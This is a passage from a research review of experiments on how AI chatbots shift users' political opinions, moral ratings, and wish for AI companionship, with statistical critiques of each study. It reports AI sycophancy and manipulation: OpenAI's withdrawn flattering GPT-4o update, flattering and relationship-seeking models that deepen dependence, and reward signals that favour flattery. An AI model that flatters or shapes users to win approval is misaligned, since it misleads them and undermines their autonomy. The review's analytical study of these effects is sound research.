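| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with a chatbot that supported her than after talking with one that supported Donald Trump. Because the chatbots argued for opposing candidates, each moved people by only half of that gap if they were equally persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, puts the effect of political advertising on people's votes at less than one percentage point.

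It is unclear how wary participants were. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in the American experiment called the AI neutral and non-judgemental.

A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues concerned a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. Fifty strong opponents talked with a chatbot that favoured it and ended up 15 points more supportive than 49 others who talked with a control chatbot. They also became about 8 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis did not measurably change.

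Newer systems are probably more persuasive than the ones in these experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was better at changing people's attitudes than elite debaters, including four world champions.

Many people would welcome some of this influence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them, which lastingly weakened their belief. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a later experiment with people who distrusted the COVID-19 vaccine, cautiously estimates the original effect at about half a standard deviation. It found that the chatbot weakened such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. An assistant under a strict ban on influence could not try to change these beliefs.

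### What remained after a month

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about ten points. When questioned again a month later, people retained between 36% and 42% of that shift, or roughly four points.

Lin and colleagues followed up with their American participants more than a month later and estimated that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted. That estimate is the coefficient, 0.34, from a regression that predicts each person's change at follow-up from their immediate change, holding their first answer constant. But a positive coefficient would be expected even if the conversation had no lasting effect. In Kiley and Vaisey's settled model, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, so with little noise the coefficient would be close to 0.5.

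Comparing the randomised groups is a cleaner test. At follow-up, the gap between people who had talked with rival chatbots was about 26% of its original size. That is roughly three quarters of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Voting support for Harris was still 3.0 points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), but there was no difference for Trump. About 16% of participants didn't return, and the smaller sample could easily miss a modest effect. The British result is therefore much better evidence that political persuasion by AI can last for a month.

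### Moral ratings and regression to the mean

Some Canadians who were already 100% certain to vote were on average 1.2 points less certain after talking with a chatbot that supported their own candidate, Mark Carney. The chatbot may not have caused this drop. Nobody can go above 100%, so any noise in the second answer lowers the average. This is regression to the mean. When researchers select people for an extreme answer, their next answer will on average be less extreme, even if nothing happens in between. Lin and colleagues explain a similar drop in Poland this way. A control group guards against mistaking this effect for the chatbot's influence, but only if the controls' first answers were just as extreme.

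In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly students, to rate eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating a scenario, each participant talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

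| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot argued for leniency** (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| **Chatbot argued for strictness** (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Neutral conversation** (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. However, the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5 (at exactly 5, the direction was random), so noise in the first ratings alone would move later ratings the same way.

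The neutral conversations don't show how much of the change in ratings was noise, because their average combines high ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise. The main measure of persuasion has the same flaw, so identical changes can score higher when the chatbot was trying to persuade. For example, if one rating falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 2 to 3, the proportional changes are 0.125 and 0.5. In the persuasion condition, both count as successes and the average is 0.31. In the control condition, the fall counts as negative and the average is 0.19.

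Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of the conversation, and the persuaded ratings changed significantly more than the matching controls in both directions. So the immediate effect is probably real, though the result for leniency is only just significant ($p = 0.045$).

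The check on persistence is less convincing. Teng and colleagues compare the second rating with the third and conclude that the persuasion lasted, because high control ratings fell over the two weeks while the persuaded ones held steady. But if the control ratings fell towards the level of the persuaded ratings, which the chatbot had already lowered, the gap between the two groups was closing. For example, if both groups start at 7.5, the chatbot immediately lowers one to 7.0, and both are at 6.8 two weeks later, the persuaded ratings have stayed down but the chatbot's effect is gone. Testing for persistence requires comparing the first rating with the third, in persuaded and control ratings that started at the same level. The supplement doesn't report this comparison.

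A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the average rating of such scenarios is 5.8 and a person's ratings two weeks apart correlate at $r$. With no persuasion, ratings that start at an average of $x$ should end at about

$$5.8 + r(x - 5.8)$$

If $r$ is 0.5, noise alone would move the high ratings from 7.48 to 6.6 and the low ones from 3.19 to 4.5. The observed averages were 6.8 and 4.7, so noise would explain all of the change in the high ratings and nearly all of the change in the low ones. If $r$ is 0.75, noise would move the ratings only to 7.1 and 3.8, and a real effect of the chatbot would remain. Teng and colleagues don't report the correlation, but one could calculate it from their control ratings.

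They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, which regression to the mean would explain. People remember a rating they gave five minutes ago and tend to repeat it, so more of the noise shows up after two weeks. Future experiments could avoid this problem by randomizing the direction of persuasion, so that some participants who gave high ratings get arguments for strictness and others get arguments for leniency.

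### Influence that nobody planned

Researchers instructed all these chatbots and writing assistants to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong, and 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary product would rarely be so one-sided, but *IssueBench* (2025), which tests models with about 2.5 million requests for writing help on 212 issues, shows that ordinary models lean one way on some issues. The writing experiments suggest that such a lean could affect users, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

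An AI system can also shift people's judgements without arguing for anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and interacting with it made their own judgements more biased.

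Ordinary training can make a chatbot more persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the gain they predict from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the versions, and nothing suggests that the company was aiming for political persuasion. To know whether an update has made a model more influential, developers will therefore have to measure its effect on people.

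### Compared with ordinary change

In the long household panels, people's answers changed by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If opinions on the British scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the four-point shift that remained a month after a single conversation is 0.13 standard deviations, almost twice as much. But the people in the panels had also met persuasive friends and advertisements between interviews, and little of that had a lasting effect, perhaps because the influences faded or offset one another. A shift that lasts a month may be gone by the next interview two years later. An average shift also can't be compared with Kiley and Vaisey's estimate of how few people changed lastingly, because it doesn't show how many people changed.

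An assistant that someone uses every day could renew its influence before it fades. If a conversation every month shifted a person's opinion by ten points, and 40% of the total shift survived until the next conversation, the total would eventually range from about 7 points just before each conversation to about 17 just after. In practice, people would probably become harder to persuade, and none of these experiments tested repeated persuasion over months.

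The experiments also measured different things. Belief in a conspiracy theory is a belief, while the British participants' views on policy are attitudes, which may have changed because the chatbots supplied new information, some of it false. Only the choice between candidates is a preference in the strict sense, and the effect on it may be narrow. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own candidate.

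Teng and colleagues describe their results as changes in moral values, but other explanations fit at least as well. When their chatbot argued for leniency, it was instructed to raise points such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting matters right. Someone who then judges the manager less harshly may be imagining the case differently while still disapproving of favouritism as much as before. After two weeks, there was also no overall effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved, which counts against a broad change in values.

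If a false claim changed someone's opinion, correcting the claim might change it back. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to undo the assistant's influence, and their results suggest that correction won't always work, though they told people about the assistant's bias rather than refuting its arguments. The experiments make it plausible that months of reassurance could change what Alice believes about her diet. They don't show whether the reassurance would also make her want more of it, because none of the researchers asked people what kind of answers they wanted from an AI.

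## Experiments on whether AI use increases the wish for AI

Developers use ratings and repeat use to measure how much people want to use AI and what kind of AI they want. Changes in these preferences therefore matter more for training than changes in people's political opinions. A system that makes people want more of it will score well on both measures, which can start the feedback loop between users and training.

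### Choosing the same listener again

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

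Afterwards, participants chose a listener for their next significant experience. Of those who had talked with an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences and choices influence later ones.

It's tempting to conclude that five minutes with an AI made people want AI more. But the published group sizes also show what each group had chosen beforehand:

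| Listener | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| **Human stranger** (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the change came from people who talked with a stranger and then wanted AI less. The groups also differed slightly at the start, so the effect is closer to 19 percentage points than to 25. Because every participant had a conversation and the wording of the question changed a little, the experiments can't show how people would have chosen without a conversation.

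People's expectations help explain the result. People who talked with a stranger then rated strangers as 1.23 points less judgemental on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who talked with the AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than expected. Both groups seem to have corrected beliefs that were too pessimistic. Only people who had asked for an AI rated it higher than the human listeners, although its messages were about equally empathetic to those who hadn't asked for one.

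Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants said who they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

| Topics | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
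|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| **Free choice** | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| **Non-personal** | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjustment for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal-topic group as in the non-personal group, and a little over twice as high in the free-choice group. Only the personal-topic group had a clearly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group. Familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain this, since the non-personal group also used it every day and barely changed. Personal conversation seems to have made the difference, and a small amount was enough, since only about 10% of conversations in the free-choice group were mainly emotional.

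However, it is worrying that the personal group already chose AI 11 points more often than the non-personal group at the start. With roughly 330 people in each group, random assignment would very rarely produce such a gap. Selective dropout is a likelier cause, because 2,539 people enrolled and fewer than half were analyzed. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been quicker to leave the personal group. Adjusting for initial preferences removes the initial gap, but it can't remove a difference in how readily the remaining people would come to prefer AI.

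If the effect is real, it could reach people who never sought a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support often begins during ordinary tasks, as when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up complaining about a colleague. They add that companies amplify this shift when they reward systems for the time users spend and how often they return.

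### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but in drug addiction and gambling, wanting can increase while liking decreases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same separation in people who talk to AI.

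The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction by an adjustable amount. Adding the vector to a Llama model made it warmer, more humorous and more willing to talk about feelings and experiences as if it had them, while subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. They created five versions of the model, ranging from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most eager for a relationship).

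The trials involved 3,534 British adults. In the larger one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
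|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, all conversations | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank because people grew slightly bored with them and slowly came to appreciate the cold ones. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations, as developers often do, would overestimate a warm model's advantage after a month by a factor of nearly three.

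Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model's relationship-seeking was set to +0.5, while the most effusive version put people off. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their Llama model set to +0.28. A company that kept making such a model warmer for as long as its ratings improved would, without intending to, end up near the level that creates the most attachment.

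One session had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later, so the increase seems to depend on repeated use. Talking about personal matters rather than politics raised the intention to seek companionship by another 7.5 points.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much participants wanted the AI no longer tracked how much they liked it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that warm models increased the wish for companionship. Even at the end, people found the warm versions more engaging on average, so they had some reason to want more of them. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week. The wording hadn't changed, but being sad that the conversations "are finished this week" now meant being sad about losing the AI for good.

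Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% would show both ($0.68 \times 0.41$), so the 23% isn't evidence of a separate group of dependent users. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Warm versions led to one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

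Talking with a warm model for four weeks made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were in a better mood after talking with a warm model than with a cold one, but this benefit faded over the month.

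### Three weeks of flattery

The steering vector also made the model more likely to flatter, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement but kept the instructions on tone the same. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

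People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the flattering AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI.

However, the difference in whom people wanted to consult appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick judgement about two chatbots than a wish that grows with use. Participants answered a question about AI chatbots in general at the start, but the weekly question was about their own chatbot, so the weekly answers have no proper baseline. The feeling of being understood did grow over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the flattering AI.

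Users of the flattering AI were less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral AI (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though both groups spent about as much time with others. Flattery may raise the standard people set for their friends, much as better models may have raised the standards of Chatbot Arena's voters. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a flattering AI led people to expect that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort. But the no-AI group took only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones that tracked satisfaction, so the neutral AI may instead have made human contact more satisfying.

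Ibrahim and colleagues then let 500 other people try all three styles, unlabelled, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. A preference dataset built from these choices would have favoured the flattering style, and a reward model trained on it would have been trained without any record that people chose that style for something other than the advice.

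### A useful discovery or an unhelpful want

A harmless explanation for much of this is that people learn from experience that AI is useful to them. Alice may turn to her assistant more often because she has found that it calms her at midnight, when her friends are asleep. The short experiments by Shi and colleagues fit this explanation well, since people updated their beliefs after trying something, and a conversation with a stranger changed people's choices at least as much as one with an AI. Preventing people from learning this would be a kind of lock-in.

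People could also come to want something that doesn't benefit them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' wish for AI companionship grew while their enjoyment faded, and their psychosocial health didn't improve. This suggests that the companionship didn't benefit them, but many worthwhile pastimes don't change scores on a depression questionnaire after four weeks either. Both explanations may apply to the same person, who has learned that an AI is pleasant company and hasn't noticed seeing less of friends.

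Ratings and return visits can't separate the two explanations, because both predict more of each. Other measurements could help:

- **Well-being.** If people have discovered something useful, their lives should on average go no worse. This can't settle the matter alone, because people value other things too, as Derek valued poetry.
- **Later regret.** The clearest sign of an unhelpful want is a person who keeps using an AI while wishing they didn't. Approval is weaker evidence, since people may approve of a change because it has changed them.
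- **Choices after a break.** A craving kept alive by daily use should weaken after some weeks away, while knowledge of what an AI is good for should mostly remain. Habits can also survive a break, so going back to the AI proves less than staying away.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks later, 14 of 65 people (22%) were still using the chatbot, and 40 of 65 (62%) were still playing the games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. For most people, then, the chatbot was less habit-forming than the word games, though a few could still have become strongly attached to it.

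*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up an earlier experiment in which some participants had used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. A year later, these participants didn't differ detectably from the others in dependence on AI, attitudes to it or trouble controlling their use. With 114 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a lasting effect of the size that Shi or Kirk and their colleagues found.

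Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical work. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Some of them said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change.

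Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group. However, ChatGPT records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference in use. People may have cut back on other assistants, or they may have come to think of themselves as lighter users without using AI less. The study also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the people who wanted it most.

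| Study | Well-being | Later regret | Choices after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Not in this analysis | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | No benefit from warm models | No | Intentions only, after a single session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No difference in mood between AI styles | No | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | No overall effect on social health | No | Most stopped using the chatbot |
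| Suh and colleagues | No clear difference in loneliness | Trouble controlling use, which is related | No detectable difference in dependence after a year |
| Zhao and colleagues | Less loneliness without AI | No | Less use reported, no clear change in records |

The largest gap in the evidence is on whether people regret wanting AI. Some people do want it against their own judgement. One user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still could not stop. Reports like this come from people who chose to post about their problem, so they can't show how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

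A trial could start by asking people how they would feel about coming to prefer an AI for personal problems. After a month of use, the researchers would take the AI away, ask again several weeks later, then restore access and record what people did. If Alice said at the start that she would hate to depend on a chatbot, said the same after the break, and then went straight back to it, that would be much better evidence of an unhelpful want than any rating she gave while using it.

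## Evidence from deployed feeds and chatbots

In the trials of chatbot use, researchers told people how often to talk to an AI and sometimes what to talk about. Ordinary use shows what happens without such instructions, but researchers can rarely decide who uses a product, so causes are harder to establish. Social media feeds are a partial exception, because researchers can change one setting for a random group of users.

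### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Randomly chosen users, all of whom had agreed to take part, got a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy posts. Yet after three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not differ measurably from those of people who had kept the algorithm. Meta, which owns both platforms, could not censor the findings, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

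Guess and colleagues' results don't rule out that feeds change political opinions, because the study only took the algorithm away from people who were already used to it, and any influence it had on them might outlast it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before.

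| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column differs significantly from zero. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If its influence lasted only while people used it, switching it off should have moved them back by a similar amount. The estimate for switching it off is 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05, which rules out a reversal of that size.

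The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. Those activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, because it shows posts from the accounts someone follows. Among people assigned the algorithm after using the chronological feed, conservative accounts made up nine percentage points more of what the chronological feed would now show them. Carroll and colleagues list chronological posts among the possible meanings of "doing nothing", but a long-standing user's chronological feed already reflects the algorithm's earlier influence.

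This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, though there are other possibilities. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and may have differed in ways nobody measured. The platforms, their owners and the years also differed. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the time of the study, so the comparison group didn't have the ordinary feed throughout. The result also depends on which attitudes a study measures, since X's algorithm had no measurable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties either. Such hostility can respond to a change aimed directly at it, though. In a 2024 experiment reported by The Decoder, filtering hostile political posts out of the X feeds of 1,256 users affected their feelings towards opponents.

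X's algorithm promoted popular posts, which received almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The change in opinion could be a side effect of this, since the experiments don't show that the algorithm had learned to change people because doing so served its objective.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April because it flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback, with too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

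A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although neither signal has changed its view of either answer. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.)

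OpenAI's tests missed the problem for related reasons. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the model, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

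OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Giving long-term satisfaction more weight carries a risk that Carroll and colleagues identified, because a system that optimizes over a longer period can have a stronger incentive to change the people who will judge it. If someone is satisfied after six months, the developer still needs to know whether the assistant fulfilled that person's original wishes or replaced them.

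The episode shows that user ratings can change a deployed model in ways its developer did not intend, but not that the model changed its users. The update was available for only a few days, and users could have liked being agreed with long before then.

### What chat logs reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to be disempowering.

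One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". A separate check was for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret over a message the chatbot had written. The rates of severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
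|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that labeled everything "mild" would fail this test only on conversations that humans rated severe. Severe cases are also rare, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the severe cases in the first row would be errors.

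Conversations about personal subjects carried the most risk. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Users usually invited the influence by asking whether they were wrong or what they should do, and they seldom objected to the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. For each kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because regret counted as one of the signs. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so approval may not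 fall until someone notices the harm.

A reward model trained on such ratings might therefore encourage disempowering answers. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering ones. When they selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers per prompt, the rate of disempowering answers changed little. Users apparently preferred such answers; the reward model did not favour them, but it did little to prevent them.

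Among conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Improvements in the models alone could also produce the trend, because if fewer people complain about broken code, personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

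In the main sample, the researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, the category closest to induced preference change. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not have detected a change that built up over months. A single transcript might show a user asking for reassurance and getting it, but not whether the user would have asked six months earlier.

### The lock-in hypothesis

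*The Lock-in Hypothesis* predicts that the feedback loop between people and models could leave everyone holding the same false belief so firmly that new evidence hardly affects it. In this loop, people take a model's repetition of their own beliefs as independent confirmation.

The mathematical version has one AI and $N-1$ people, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes new observations at every step and also hears the AI's estimate, which draws on everybody's. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's a weight of $\lambda_2$. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes their own evidence, so they count that evidence again. The group settles on a false value if

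$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and finds the truth otherwise. Take 100 people, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$. The product is 2, so each trip from the people to the AI and back doubles the weight of old evidence, while new observations arrive at a constant rate. Errors from the first few rounds soon outweigh everything learned later. If people trust the AI a quarter as much, the product is 0.5, repeated evidence fades and the truth wins.

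Whether the condition holds with millions of users depends on how $\lambda_1$ changes as the population grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, each user's weight is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, which means people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The researchers acknowledge that trust tends to shrink in larger groups, and that fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge work against lock-in. The model also assumes that there is a true value the group can fail to reach. For preferences, the equivalent failure would be a consensus that looks like millions of independent judgements but mostly repeats a few early ones.

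The researchers also simulated the process in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an authority who seemed to be an expert but only summarised the group's beliefs. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, since the simulated people had to consult the authority in every round and received no new evidence. It is more surprising that they converged near an extreme rather than in the middle.

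For evidence from real users, the researchers used a year of data from WildChat, which also contains conversations with GPT-4. The data included 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. A language model extracted the concepts in people's messages, and the main analysis kept the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers then measured how far apart these concepts were in a tree of topics, as an indicator of how varied people's thinking was.

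The researchers looked for a sudden bend in the diversity trend when the site switched to a newer version of GPT. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date suggests the switch caused it. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test. Overall, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

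These results fit the hypothesis, but also simpler explanations. A new version may refuse different requests or be better at different tasks, and people will adjust what they ask. The trend could change in the same way even if OpenAI had trained the new version on no recent user data. The subjects people raise are also poor evidence of what they believe, since a student who asks for essays on both sides of the abortion debate may have a firm view that never appears in the messages.

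The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments. Giving the new version to a random half of users would show whether the update itself reduces diversity. To test the loop, a company would need two versions that differ only in whether they were trained on recent data from users.

### Changes in how people speak and write

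Influence on vocabulary is easier to trace than influence on beliefs, because early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024) searched for these words in 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted podcasts. They compared each word with a mix of words that ChatGPT did not favour but had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than expected from this comparison. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

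Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in such words in a smaller set of podcasts, but no clear trend in the words' synonyms. They leave open whether AI caused the rise.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the word was chosen at random, it is clear that the chatbot caused the difference, but an effect after three minutes is weak evidence of a lasting change.

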